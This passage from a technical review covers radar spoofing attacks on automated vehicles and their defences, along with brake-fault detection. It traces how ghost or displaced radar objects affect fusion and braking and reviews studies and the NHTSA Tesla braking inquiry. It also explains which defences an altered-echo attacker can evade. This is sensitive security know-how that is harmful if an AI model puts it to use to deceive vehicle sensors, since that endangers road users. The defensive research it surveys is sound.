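A displaced object may be harder to reject than a ghost, because the camera does show a vehicle. The camera can reveal the contradiction if the forged return shifts the vehicle sideways, but if only the distance is false, both sensors place the vehicle in the same direction. A single camera estimates distance much less accurately than radar, so the software may match the two detections and adopt the radar's false distance.

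### Prediction and the decision to brake

The prediction stage extrapolates each object's movement over the next few seconds, so it has little effect on a stationary false object. According to Zhang and colleagues, Baidu Apollo smooths each object's path first and may make no prediction for an object that moves too slowly. Prediction can enlarge the effect of a moving false object, because an object at medium distance that seems to be drifting into the lane becomes a predicted conflict close ahead. An attacker could therefore avoid placing a false object close to the car, but the false movement would have to be precise and continuous. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which sustaining a prediction error over six frames was substantially harder than causing one in a single frame.

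The vehicle predicts no path for an object that the radar and camera both miss. If an object appears to be in the next lane, its predicted path looks harmless, so the planner treats the lane ahead as free.

Finally, the planner checks the car's intended path for objects and divides the distance to each by the closing speed to get the time to collision. For the ghost at 50 m, this is 1.8 seconds, which calls for immediate hard braking. A ghost at 150 m leaves 5.4 seconds, so the car can slow gently at first, and there is time for data from the other sensors to reveal that the radar is wrong. The ghost must also persist to keep the car braking. If it vanishes after half a second of full braking, the car has slowed by about 14 km/h and can release the brakes.

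Some driver-assistance software gives little weight to stationary radar returns, because bridges, signs and metal covers in the road produce them too. This suppresses the ghost in the example, but it means the software relies largely on the camera to detect a real broken-down car.

### The trade-off between fusion rules

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) names each error. A "safety-critic ghost" is a harmless situation that the sensing system classes as dangerous, and a "safety-critic miss" is a dangerous one that it classes as harmless. A ghost makes the car brake unnecessarily, so the danger comes mainly from the traffic behind. A miss makes the car brake late or not at all, so it may hit the obstacle. A displaced vehicle can cause a ghost if it appears nearer than it is, or a miss if it appears farther away.

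The paper argues that ordinary measurement errors seldom matter, because a car that drives comfortably stays well away from unsafe distances. That is reasonable for errors of a few centimetres, but a forged return can make a vehicle appear several metres from its true position.

No rule for combining sensors minimises both false detections and missed obstacles. Suppose a car has three sensors, each of which reports a ghost in 1% of harmless situations and misses the obstacle in 1% of dangerous ones, independently of the others. The table gives the error rates for the whole car, first without an attack and then with an attack that always deceives the radar.

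| The car brakes if | Ghosts, no attack | Ghosts, radar deceived | Misses, no attack | Misses, radar deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any one sensor reports an obstacle | 3% | 100% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| at least two report it | 0.03% | 2% | 0.03% | 2% |
| all three report it | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 3% | 100% |

An attacker who controls the radar's report can stop the car if one sensor is enough to trigger braking, or prevent braking by hiding an obstacle if all three sensors must agree. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* analyses the majority rule in the middle row, under which deceiving the radar alone can neither trigger nor prevent braking. Deceiving one sensor still raises each error rate almost seventyfold, because an error by either of the other two is then enough to cause a wrong decision.

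The small numbers depend on the sensors failing independently. Heavy rain can affect a camera and a lidar at the same time, and software that processes all the data together can spread one sensor's error to the others. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes this objection to the common design that merges camera, radar and lidar data into a single picture. Although the sensors overlap, they do not back each other up, because the system needs all of them to build that picture. The paper proposes two independent subsystems, which would both have to fail at exactly the same time to cause a sensing failure. This holds for missed obstacles if either subsystem can trigger braking alone, but then a false object in either one will also make the vehicle brake.

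Fusion software usually weighs the evidence instead of counting votes. A planner can also slow gently when one sensor reports an obstacle and brake fully when two do. This makes each error less harmful but doesn't remove the trade-off.

### Camera-radar fusion with false radar data

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much false radar data affects fusion in five openly available models. The study used nuScenes, a public set of camera, radar and lidar recordings from real traffic. Two of the models, RADIANT and CRN, detect objects. The other three, RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN, estimate the distance to what each part of the camera image shows.

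The team altered the radar points in the recordings and left the camera images unchanged. They falsified the points' distances by 50, 100 or 200%, removed 30, 50 or 70% of the points, or added 10, 30 or 50% more as ghost points. The table shows the results at the highest level of each attack, using mean average precision for the detectors (0 to 1, higher is better) and mean absolute error for the distance models (lower is better).

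| Model and measure | No attack | Distances falsified by 200% | 70% of points removed | 50% ghost points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT, precision | 0.380 | 0.365 | 0.370 | 0.372 |
| CRN, precision | 0.575 | 0.530 | 0.559 | 0.537 |
| RC-PDA, distance error | 0.884 | 1.069 | 0.920 | 0.906 |
| Cam&mmWave, distance error | 2.037 | 2.307 | 2.091 | 2.072 |
| DORN, distance error | 2.258 | 2.637 | 2.307 | 2.291 |

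The largest loss for a detector was about 8%, when CRN received falsified distances. The distance models were more sensitive to false distances, and RC-PDA's error rose by 21%. Removing most of the radar points or adding ghost points had little effect on these models. With 10% ghost points, both detectors scored slightly higher than without an attack, so the smallest differences in the table probably mean little.

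Attacks on the camera did far more damage than attacks on the radar. Strong blurring cut the precision of both detectors by about a quarter, and vertical motion blur raised the error of Cam&mmWave to about five times its normal value. Even without an attack, the detectors scored differently in the camera and radar experiments (0.473 and 0.575, respectively, for CRN), so only the relative losses are comparable.

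Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models use radar. A typical detector first proposes objects from the camera image, then keeps only the radar points that match one of them. It therefore discards a ghost with nothing visible at its position, while a car missing from the radar data still appears in the image. The models' protection against false radar data depends on the camera, so it is weakest in darkness or fog, when radar should contribute most.

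The small losses do not show that a car with such a model would ignore a ghost. The scores are averages over many objects and scenes, so a single ghost in the lane ahead would hardly change them, even if it made the car brake. The attacks also did not target any particular object, and the study included neither a tracker nor a planner. The results are good evidence that camera-led fusion tolerates general corruption of the radar data, but weak evidence about one persistent, well-placed ghost. They do not cover production systems in which radar alone can trigger braking.

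### How rarely anyone tests the whole car

Two reviews found that few researchers have tested sensor attacks against fusion. Zhang and colleagues tabulated 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, and the original experiments included sensor fusion for only four. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, April 2026) examined 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, of which seven targeted fusion and only seven dealt with radar alone. Most of the 48 relied on recorded data or simulation, and 15 included tests in the real world. The two reviews selected and counted their material differently, so their figures should not be added together.

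The gap makes published success rates hard to interpret. An attack that deceives a detector in 90% of frames may never affect braking, because a later stage discards the error. Zhang and colleagues also warn against test systems that just connect a detector, a tracker and a predictor. Apollo and Autoware, another open-source driving program, choose between several algorithms according to the situation, and an attack may succeed against only one of them. Zhang and colleagues' maps are qualitative and do not supply the missing success rates. Of the 15 specialists they asked to assess the maps, 53% approved of how the maps represented uncertainty, the lowest rating for any aspect of the method.

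The lack of tests is not evidence of safety either. Khan and colleagues criticise papers that demonstrate an attack on one sensor and then recommend fusion as the remedy without testing it. In their own simulation, they inserted a false pedestrian at matching positions in camera images and lidar data to deceive software that combines the two. They assumed that an attacker could produce both signals in the right place at the right time. The simulation therefore tests how the fusion software responds to two matching errors, but not how hard it would be to cause them on a road.

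*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) tested the whole chain from false object to braking decision, using mirrors to create a phantom object in a real vehicle's lidar data. Autoware planned the route and controlled the vehicle, with a safety driver on board only for emergencies. In every successful attack, the vehicle began its procedure for stopping at an obstacle, though the response varied with the angle of the mirror. In one case, the phantom appeared far down the planned path, and Autoware immediately abandoned the plan and ordered a full stop.

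The nearest equivalent for radar is the car-park test by Sun and colleagues, in which a human driver carried out the software's decisions, so the software did not operate the brakes itself. The mirror experiment shows that a false object can make a real vehicle brake, but it used a different sensor, so it does not show how often a forged radar return would do the same.

### Unexpected braking without an attacker

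Cars also brake unnecessarily when nobody is attacking them. The largest recent US case began in February 2022, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into an estimated 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Drivers had complained that the cars slowed suddenly under adaptive cruise control or Tesla's more advanced driver assistance, although the lane ahead was clear. NHTSA closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026 and announced the decision on 2 July (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026).

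Drivers sent NHTSA 1,182 complaints, whose reference numbers appear in NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026), and Tesla supplied 25,731 reports. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which closed the case, gives a total of 25,900 without duplicates and records no crashes, injuries or deaths.

Typically, a car at motorway speed slowed by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds. It did not stop or leave its lane, and the driver usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. NHTSA cited these points and the "low demonstrated hazard" when it closed the case. New reports had also fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 up to the closure. Tesla had released software updates to address the problem in February and March 2022, but publicity also affected the numbers, since complaints rose around a recall and the opening of the inquiry. NHTSA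 added that closing the case did not rule out a safety defect.

Radar forgery plays no part in this case. Ordinary radar ghosts cannot explain all of it either, because false braking evidently continued after Tesla switched from combined radar and camera sensing to cameras alone in mid-2021. Some of Tesla's data was consistent with that change, and many drivers reported sunny roads with shadows.

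With no crash in 25,900 reports, the true rate is probably below one crash in 8,600 such events, if the reports are a fair sample. That is reassuring about short slowdowns with an attentive driver. It is much less reassuring about a forged ghost that causes an emergency stop, because the complaints did not concern AEB, which NHTSA treated as separate. It is also less reassuring about driverless cars, which have nobody to press the accelerator.

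An emergency stop leaves the traffic behind far less room. If the following driver brakes in the same way 1.5 seconds later, the gap shrinks by the speed lost times 1.5 seconds. A slowdown of 20 mph shrinks it by 13 m, but a full stop from 100 km/h shrinks it by 42 m, which is more than many drivers leave.

Complaints are a better measure of false braking than of missed obstacles. A driver notices when a car brakes for nothing, but may not notice that a sensor missed an obstacle if the driver brakes first or another sensor detects it in time.

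## Checking that radar returns are genuine

If a car could recognise a forged return, it would no longer have to choose between braking for objects that aren't there and missing real obstacles. Because the radar controls its own transmission, it can change the signal in ways a forger cannot predict, then check whether the returning wave shows the same changes. Other checks test whether the reported object behaves like a real one, without changing the signal.

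Few researchers have worked on this problem. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, lists two works on detecting forged millimetre-wave radar signals, both from 2021, but at least six on detecting forged satellite navigation signals.

### Unpredictable transmission

A forger who generates a signal has to predict the radar's next sweep. *BlueFMCW* (Moon, Park and Kim, 2020) proposed cutting each sweep into 32 pieces and transmitting them in random order. A real echo arrives in the same order, so its beat frequency stays constant. A forged sweep in any other order produces a beat frequency that jumps from piece to piece, so the Fourier transform spreads its energy over many distances. The receiver then sorts the pieces by frequency, which restores a continuous wave and the radar's full distance resolution.

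In the simulation, a real object stood 25 m away while one to ten other radars sent interfering or forged signals. With an ordinary radar, the real object's peak typically had 1.6 times the power of the strongest false peak. With the shuffled sweep, it had almost 80 times the power, even when the other radars shuffled their sweeps too. With an unsuitable sweep rate, however, the forged energy fell on two frequencies instead of 131, and the ratio dropped to about a fifth.

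Shuffling turns the forged energy into noise rather than removing it. Moon and colleagues consider a higher noise level less critical than a ghost. It is less likely to cause unnecessary braking, but it can hide a pedestrian, whose echo is weak. The team had simulated the radar but not yet built it, and the simulated sweep covered about 5 GHz, as much as the whole band from 76 to 81 GHz.

Sun and colleagues tested a simpler version on real equipment. Their radar started each sweep with a random phase, which its software accounted for when processing the echo. The forged signal lacked these phases, so it appeared as a smear with no distinct peak. Random starting frequencies also prevented any meaningful false reading. The paper illustrates the effect but gives no detection rate.

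Hunt and colleagues varied the start of each frame by a random offset with a standard deviation of one microsecond. Each microsecond of offset shifts a phantom by 150 m, so this is enough to scatter it over hundreds of metres, and the attacker could no longer place the false object accurately. Random timing protects much less well against removals, because the attacker could still hide the real target by spreading clutter over a wide range of distances and speeds, which does not require precise timing.

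In 2023, Hunt and colleagues wrote that no commercial radar could randomly change its sweep rate, sweep period and frame length from frame to frame. Qian and Pathak have since programmed random pauses between sweeps on a commercial 77 GHz radar from Texas Instruments (*Toward Spoofing-Resilient and Communication-Integrated MmWave Radar Sensing*, 2025), so at least this form of randomness no longer needs special hardware.

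Changing the sweep rate has a bigger drawback, because the radar cannot simply combine sweeps with different rates into one speed measurement. When Qian and Pathak alternated between two rates, the range of measurable speeds halved, so a radar with a limit of 140 km/h would confuse speeds above 70 km/h with others. Sending all the sweeps at one rate before those at the other preserved the range but made similar speeds harder to separate.

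### Receiving with the transmitter off

*Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) proposes a test called PyCRA for any sensor that emits a signal and measures what comes back. The sensor switches off its transmitter at random moments. A real object cannot reflect a signal that the sensor did not send, so anything still arriving must come from another source. Even a forger who notices the silence needs some time to stop, and the sensor can detect the forged signal during that delay.

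The sensor's own signal also takes time to fade. PyCRA models this fading and subtracts the predicted signal from the measurement to get a residual. If the average squared residual over the silent period exceeds a threshold based on normal noise, PyCRA raises an alarm. In one example, the forged signal disappeared within 2 ms while the sensor's own signal took 35 ms to fade, but PyCRA still detected the forgery from the residual.

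Shoukry and colleagues tested the method on RFID readers and on magnetic sensors of the type that measures wheel speed. They name radar as a possible use but did not test it. The timing looks favourable for radar, because echoes from within 150 m end within one microsecond of the transmitter stopping. Silencing one sweep in a frame of 256 would also remove only 0.4% of the signal. If the radar kept its internal sweep running during the silence, it could identify which object is false, because a forged return that matched the sweep would still form a peak at its usual distance.

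On a busy road, however, other cars' radars also transmit during the pause, and PyCRA treats every foreign signal as an attack. Most of these signals would raise the noise level without forming a peak, so a version of PyCRA for radar would have to look for peaks instead of energy. A car with the same radar model could still occasionally cause a false alarm.

Shoukry and colleagues also describe a "confusion phase", in which the sensor transmits so weakly that an attacker takes longer to notice when it stops. This suits radar poorly because the signal reaches the attacker directly, and is far stronger there than the echo that returns to the radar. If the radar reduced its power enough to confuse the attacker, it would already be unable to detect its own echo.

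### Why an altered echo passes these tests

Both defences assume that the attacker generates a signal and so has to know what the radar is transmitting and when. An attacker doesn't need this information if they use a device that receives the radar's wave, shifts its frequency and sends it back. The received wave already contains whatever random phase, starting frequency or timing the radar used. When the radar stops transmitting, the device has nothing to send back, so it stops almost immediately too.

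The randomness doesn't help because the outgoing and returning waves both contain it, as with a true echo, so the mixer cancels it. The added shift f remains and moves the object by c·f/(2S), as with a predictable sweep. The only radar setting in this formula is the sweep rate S. A shift of 6 MHz moves the object by 30 m at 30 MHz per microsecond but by 36 m at 25 MHz per microsecond. A radar that alternates between the two rates would report an object jumping back and forth by 6 m, which no vehicle does. Qian and Pathak point out that this protection isn't conclusive either, since an attacker may be able to measure each sweep's rate quickly enough to compensate.

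PyCRA also assumes that the measured object is trustworthy. Shoukry and colleagues argue that changing a radar's surroundings is impractical and would expose the attacker. The assumption fails when the measured object is the attacker's own vehicle, carrying a device that forges radar returns.

### Detecting an altered echo

Qian and Pathak's own method, SCR, tests in two ways for a small physical difference between genuine and forged echoes. Motion shifts the frequency of an echo in proportion to the frequency of the wave, whereas a spoofing device adds the same shift to every part of the sweep.

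One test for false speeds divides a 4 GHz sweep into a lower and an upper half, whose centres are 2 GHz apart, and measures the speed in each. An object moving at 1 m/s shifts the frequency by about 527 Hz, and this shift differs by 13.3 Hz between the halves. That difference is smaller than the 19.5 Hz the radar can normally separate, so the software searches for the peak in much finer steps. It then rescales one half so that the two peaks coincide if the object is real but stay apart if the signal has been altered.

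The other test checks for false distances, which require much larger frequency shifts. Half the sweeps are evenly spaced, and the others have pauses that vary at random by up to 20 microseconds. If a pause is 10 microseconds longer than usual, an added shift of 500 kHz turns the phase by five extra full turns, but the motion of a real object at 10 m/s turns it by only about a twentieth of a turn. The large, irregular turns scatter the false object's energy across all speeds. A real object therefore forms a peak in both sets of sweeps, while the false one forms a peak only in the evenly spaced set.

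SCR keeps the radar's normal range and resolution for measuring speed, because all sweeps have the same rate and the radar can still combine them. In the experiments, it reliably detected distance changes of about half a metre or more. The team mounted the radar on a car's bonnet and drove at up to 15 mph (24 km/h) towards a device on a tripod. The radar detected the device from about 10 m away, and both tests then distinguished it from an ordinary metal reflector.

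These results are good, but they come from short distances. Beyond 15 m, the experimental device was too weak for the radar to detect, so the experiments provide little evidence about a powerful device 50 m ahead. The largest frequency shift in the distance tests was 1 MHz, which moved the object by only 2.3 m at this radar's sweep rate. Larger shifts should be easier to recognise because they disturb the phase more, but Qian and Pathak did not test a phantom displaced by tens of metres.

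Computing time is a more serious obstacle. Normal processing took 6.5 ms per frame and SCR took 605 ms. That allows 1.6 checks a second, and a car at 100 km/h travels 17 m between checks. The speed test takes 546 ms of this time. The distance test takes only 57 ms and could run about 17 times a second by itself. Faster software would help, since the team ran SCR in MATLAB, a research environment, and not as software built for a car's embedded computer.

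The distance test also looks more suitable for motorway driving because it depends on the pauses rather than the frequency difference. Long-range car radars generally use the band from 76 to 77 GHz, and splitting a sweep only 1 GHz wide would leave the speed test with at most a quarter of the frequency difference.

SCR has two further limits. In simulations, it became unreliable when the false object had almost the same distance and speed as a real one, with a gap of less than about 10 cm or 1 m/s. A device that delayed the wave instead of shifting its frequency would also pass both tests, because real distance causes the same kind of delay. However, Qian and Pathak consider the necessary delays extremely difficult to produce, and a delay can only make an object appear farther away.

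An alarm from SCR does not prove an attack either. Researchers are developing tags for road signs that send information to passing cars by altering the radar's signal the same way an attacker does. SCR detects both the tags and attacks, so other software would have to decide whether the signal contains a legitimate message.

### Speed, distance and strength

Another check uses only data the tracker already has, comparing an object's measured speed with its change in distance over time. A 25 cm error in the change in distance produces a speed error of 1.25 m/s over 0.2 seconds, but only 0.25 m/s over a full second. Waiting longer makes the comparison more precise but leaves less distance for braking.

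This check catches forgeries in which the two disagree. It misses any that sets both consistently, which several of the published attacks can do.

Consistency is harder to achieve with a separately generated signal. Sun and colleagues note that a frequency difference between the attacker's transmitter and the radar's appears as a false speed, which they removed by calibrating their equipment beforehand. At 77 GHz, a difference of one part in a million adds an apparent 150 m/s, which the radar would report as some arbitrary speed within its range. Keeping the error below 0.3 m/s requires a match to about two parts in a billion. An altered echo avoids this problem because its frequency comes from the radar.

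The vehicle can also check whether a return's strength changes with distance as a real echo's would. Suppose an attacker stays 50 m ahead and transmits a phantom car that seems to approach from 50 m to 25 m. A real echo would become 16 times as strong, but a forged signal sent at constant power would stay equally strong. The check needs many frames because a car reflects very differently from different angles, and an attacker can pass it by adjusting the power.

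The car can also reject returns that imply impossible motion, such as a vehicle gaining 20 m/s in a tenth of a second. Sudden appearance is weaker evidence of forgery, because a real stationary car can come into view when the vehicle hiding it changes lane. A filter that rejected every object that appeared suddenly would discard some of the most urgent obstacles.

### Size and direction

A real car reflects radar waves from many points, including its bumper, wheels and corners, while a phantom created by a simple spoofing device usually appears to reflect them from only one. Rohith Reddy Vennam, who helped develop the reflecting device mmSpoof, therefore recommends radars with high enough resolution to capture several reflections from one car (UC San Diego, *Team Develops New “Attacker” Device to Improve Autonomous Car Safety*).

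Measuring a car's width at motorway distances requires fine angular resolution. A car 1.8 m wide spans only 2 degrees at 50 m. With N antenna positions spaced half a wavelength apart, a radar can separate directions about 2/N radians apart, so resolving the car's two edges takes about 55 positions. The radar that Qian and Pathak used has three transmitting and four receiving antennas, which together can act as 12 positions and separate directions about 10 degrees apart. It could measure a car's length more easily, because its 4 GHz sweep separates points less than 4 cm apart in distance.

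High-resolution radar exposes a phantom car if it has only one reflection or if its reflections do not move together as the car turns. This check is less useful for small objects, because a real motorcycle or pedestrian also has few distinct reflections at long range. Rejecting every obstacle that lacks a car-like shape would therefore remove real people from the radar's detections.

Direction alone can also expose a forged return if the apparent object and the transmitter lie in different directions from the radar. *Detecting and Mitigating Spoofing Attack Against an Automotive Radar* (Kapoor, Vora and Kang, 2018) extends multiple beamforming, in which a radar with several antennas separates signals by direction, to detect and handle forged returns. This check fails if the phantom is in line with its transmitter. A plausible direction also does not prove that an object is real. In the GhostRadar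 simulations, Xiao, Zhou and Yan placed phantoms in chosen directions (*Angular Exploitation of FMCW Radars in Autonomous Driving*). The average error at 50 m was larger than the width of a car. An imaging radar might detect this error if it changed from frame to frame, but a basic radar would not.

### Comparison with another sensor

Cameras and lidar provide evidence that does not depend on the radar wave, and the UC San Diego team recommends both as backups. Hunt and colleagues agree that other sensors could expose their attack but say this is not guaranteed, because earlier researchers had deceived software that combined lidar and camera data.

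Comparing the radar with the camera can trigger an alarm without deciding whether the car brakes. If the radar reports a vehicle 50 m ahead in daylight and the camera shows a clear road, the car can mark the radar as suspect. Even without an attacker, a dirty camera lens or radar reflections off a guardrail can cause such disagreements.

Unlike a camera, a second radar still works in fog and darkness. If the two radars use different sweep rates, comparing their readings also tests for altered echoes. For example, suppose a long-range radar sweeps at 10 MHz per microsecond and a short-range one at 30 MHz per microsecond. A device that adds 2 MHz to both signals shifts an object's apparent distance by 30 m on the first radar and 10 m on the second. The two readings for the false object then differ by 20 m, whereas those for a real object match.

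The check adds little expense if a car already has both radars and they cover the same part of the road, but many cars have only one forward-facing radar. An attacker could also pass the comparison by sending a different shift to each radar, though this would require handling both signals at once. None of the works named in this section measured how well two such radars expose a forgery on the road.

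### Learned detectors

A designer can train software on genuine signals and have it report anything unusual, without specifying what a forged return looks like. Sun and colleagues first scaled every signal to the same average power, so that the software would not simply learn to recognise strong signals. They then calculated simple statistics for each received sweep, such as how widely its strength and phase varied and how lopsided their distributions were.

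The software learned the normal range of these statistics from 3,000 genuine signals, without needing examples of attacks. It recognised 98.9% of 3,000 signals recorded during attacks and missed about 33. The method does not change the radar's transmission. Its detection rate is the clearest among the radar defences described here.

The paper calls this figure accuracy, but all 3,000 test signals came from attacks, so it measures the share of forgeries caught and not the false-alarm rate. If the software also misjudged 1.1% of genuine signals, a car that ran the check 20 times a second would have a false alarm every 4.5 seconds on average. The attacks all came from the team's own equipment, so the result does not show how well the software would work with other transmitters, or in rain and dense traffic.

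Kortz and colleagues describe a more fundamental limit. If an attacker reproduces the complete measurement of a genuine event, no software can detect the forgery from that measurement alone, however well trained it is. Nobody has produced such a copy for a moving car, but a learned detector therefore depends on forgers making mistakes. Changing the radar's transmitted signal or adding another sensor would give the car new evidence to check.

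### How often a check would raise a false alarm

Every check sometimes rejects a genuine signal, and a car repeats the check so often that even very rare errors add up. Suppose a check runs 20 times a second, or 72,000 times an hour, and wrongly fails once in a million times. It would raise a false alarm about once every 14 hours of driving. A fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would have 72,000 false alarms a day. If an attacker targeted one of these cars each day, about one alarm in 72,000 would be real.

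The usual way to reduce false alarms is to raise the alarm only after several failed checks in a row. The table shows how this affects the fleet. The third column applies if each error is independent of the last, and the fourth applies if, after one false failure, the next check also fails half the time.

| Failed checks required | Extra delay, and distance at 100 km/h | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, repeating errors |
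|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 72,000 a day | 72,000 a day |
| 2 | 0.05 s, 1.4 m | One in two weeks | 36,000 a day |
| 3 | 0.10 s, 2.8 m | One in 38,000 years | 18,000 a day |
| 5 | 0.20 s, 5.6 m | Practically none | 4,500 a day |
| 10 | 0.45 s, 12.5 m | Practically none | 140 a day |

Requiring a second failed check solves the false-alarm problem with almost no delay only if errors are independent. Real errors are more likely to repeat, because their causes last longer than the 50 ms between checks. A car may drive beside the same guardrail or behind the same interfering radar for several seconds. In that case, requiring ten failed checks in a row still leaves 140 false alarms a day, and the car travels 12.5 m further before it responds. Requiring two different checks to fail can work better if their errors have different causes, but the car then misses any forgery that passes either check.

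The extra delay also depends on how reliably the check catches a forgery. A forged return that fails 98.9% of checks will, on average, fail three in a row after barely more than three checks. One that fails only half of them takes 14 checks on average, or 0.7 seconds, in which the car travels 19 m. The full SCR method runs 1.6 checks a second, so three failures in a row take 1.8 seconds even if every check catches the forgery. A car at 100 km/h covers 50 m in that time, so it would reach the position of a ghost 50 m ahead before the alarm came.

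None of the radar tests described here was large enough to establish a false-alarm rate of one in a million. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, a developer needs to check about three million genuine signals without a false alarm. At 20 checks a second, that takes 42 hours of driving if errors are independent, and far more if the same errors tend to repeat. Checking 3,000 genuine signals without a false alarm would show only that the rate is below about one in a thousand, which allows up to 72 false alarms an hour.

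## Checking that the brakes still work

A car that correctly recognises an obstacle still needs brakes that deliver the force its computer commands. Ordinary wear or breakage can reduce that force without anyone noticing, even when every sensor works and nobody is attacking the car.

The car in the opening example had lost one of its two brake circuits, which cut its maximum deceleration from 8 m/s² to 4. Ordinary traffic seldom requires more than about 3 m/s², so the car could have made hundreds of normal stops in this state, with the intact circuit working at about twice its usual pressure.

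Automatic control makes such a loss harder to see. Adaptive cruise control or an ADS typically requests a deceleration, and the brake controller raises the pressure until the car reaches it. *Fuzzy Neural Network PID-Based Constant Deceleration Control for Automated Mine Electric Vehicles* describes such a controller, which adjusts the clamping force to hold a set deceleration whatever the vehicle's mass. The same feedback would compensate for weak brakes. If the pads produce one-sixth less friction, 20% more pressure makes up for it, and the car slows as requested. The weakness shows only when a stop needs more pressure than the system can produce. A useful check therefore compares the actual deceleration with the pressure that produced it, not just with the requested deceleration.

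Production cars generally have no sensor for braking force, so they have to infer it from other readings. According to *Development and Characterization of a Compact Device for Measuring the Braking Torque*, the only direct way to measure it had been a brake tester, a stationary bench in a workshop. The paper proposes a strain gauge on the rod that secures the caliper, the part that clamps the pads against the disc. The rod deforms slightly during braking, so the gauge could measure the force at the wheel while the car is being driven.

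### Which sensor should reveal which fault

| Fault | Where it should show | Why it can look normal |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid leak | Fluid level; extra piston travel for the same pressure | The reservoir is not yet low, or the other circuit does the work |
| Lost assistance from the booster or pump | Brake pressure too low for the pedal position or command | Gentle stops need little assistance, and some pumps run only in emergencies |
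| Worn pads | Pad wear sensor | Thin pads brake normally until the lining is gone |
| Overheated pads or discs | Deceleration too low for the pressure | The pressure is correct, and friction recovers as the parts cool |
| Stuck valve or actuator | Pressure or clamping force at that wheel; wheel speeds that differ | The other wheels make up the missing force |
| Drifting sensor | Disagreement with a sensor that measures something related | The drift is slow and each reading is plausible |

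Piston travel can reveal a leak because a circuit that has lost fluid or taken in air needs more travel to build the same pressure. In *BP Neural Network-Based Master Cylinder Pressure Estimation for EHB*, Shi, Wang and colleagues used road-test data to train a small neural network that predicts brake pressure from the piston's position and speed. Its error was 38% lower than that of a conventional model relating travel to pressure. The aim was to make the car less dependent on its pressure sensor. If manufacturers kept the sensor rather than removing it to save money, the car could compare the measured pressure with the prediction, and a measurement well below the prediction would point to a leak or air.

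### Predicting how quickly the car should slow

Like PyCRA, a brake check can use a residual, the difference between a measured value and the value a model predicts. *Hybrid Data–Mechanistic Approach to Sensor Fault Detection for Direct-Drive Electric Vehicle Motors* explains that the residual stays near zero in a healthy system if the model is accurate and nothing disturbs the signals. Disturbances can push the residual over the alarm threshold when there is no fault, or hide a real one.

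For brakes, the prediction starts with the fluid pressure. If the pressure is 30 bar and the piston at each front wheel has an area of 25 cm², the piston presses the pads together with 7,500 N. With a friction coefficient of 0.4 on each side of the disc, the pads hold the disc back with 6,000 N. The pads grip the disc 12 cm from its centre and the tyre meets the road at a radius of 32 cm, so the braking force at the road is 2,250 N per front wheel. The two front wheels produce 4,500 N, and if the smaller rear brakes add 1,500 N, the total is 6,000 N.

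With F_b for the braking force, F_d for air and rolling resistance, m for the mass, g for gravitational acceleration and s for the slope (positive uphill), the predicted deceleration is

a = (F_b + F_d)/m + g·s

The residual is the measured deceleration minus this value. At 100 km/h, air and rolling resistance add about 500 N in a typical car, or 0.25 m/s² if its mass is 2,000 kg. They matter less at town speeds, and the rest of the example leaves them out.

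On a level road, 6,000 N slows a 2,000 kg car at 3.0 m/s². If the car slows at only 2.5 m/s², the residual is −0.5 m/s², which corresponds to losing one-sixth of the braking force. The friction coefficient may have dropped from 0.4 to 0.33 while the pressure sensor correctly reads 30 bar.

But the same 6,000 N also slows a 2,400 kg car at 2.5 m/s². If the computer assumes 2,000 kg, it can't distinguish 400 kg of passengers and luggage from a one-sixth loss of braking force. A 5% downhill slope has almost the same effect, because it reduces the deceleration by about 0.5 m/s². A 5% climb adds about 0.5 m/s² and makes up for the weak brakes, so a computer that ignores the slope detects no fault.

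The ambiguity is greatest for lorries, whose mass can more than double with a full load. *Real-Time Dynamic Brake Assessment for Heavy Commercial Vehicle Safety* (2020) describes a model that assesses a commercial vehicle's brakes while the vehicle is moving, whatever its weight. The model uses the linear relationship between brake pressure and deceleration, calculates coefficients for every stop made at constant pressure, and accounts for elevation. The developers validated it with real-world data from Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

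### Separating load and slope from a brake fault

A car can work out the slope by measuring its deceleration in two ways. The wheel speeds show how quickly it is slowing, including the effect of gravity. An accelerometer aligned with the road measures the deceleration caused by the brakes and air resistance, but not gravity's pull along the slope. On a 5% descent, a 2,000 kg car with working brakes that apply 6,000 N slows at 2.5 m/s² according to its wheel speeds, while its accelerometer reads 3.0 m/s². The difference of 0.5 m/s², divided by g, gives the slope.

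The method is less reliable in hard braking because the car's nose dips, which tilts the accelerometer. Each degree of tilt changes the reading by about 0.17 m/s². The wheels can also slip, and their speed is then lower than the car's.

The computer has to estimate the car's mass from a manoeuvre that does not involve the brakes, such as acceleration. If it used braking, weak brakes would look like extra load, and the inflated mass estimate would hide the fault. A net driving force of 4,000 N accelerates a 2,000 kg car at 2.0 m/s² but a 2,400 kg car at only 1.7 m/s². Braking at 2.5 m/s² is normal if the car pulled away like a 2,400 kg vehicle, but if it pulled away like a 2,000 kg vehicle, one-sixth of the braking force is missing.

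Driving at constant speed on a level road reveals little about the vehicle's mass, because the driving force only balances air and rolling resistance. *Optimizing the Driving Profile for Vehicle Mass Estimation* (2025) therefore looks for speed profiles that make the mass easier to estimate. *Real-Time Dynamic Mass Learning Algorithm for Connected and Automated Light-Duty Vehicles* (2025) estimates it in real driving, and *Online Estimation of The Road Grade and The Gross Weight* (Tosun, 2024) estimates mass and slope together for an electric shuttle. The vehicle must restart the estimate whenever its passengers or cargo may have changed, so the estimate is least certain at the start of a trip.

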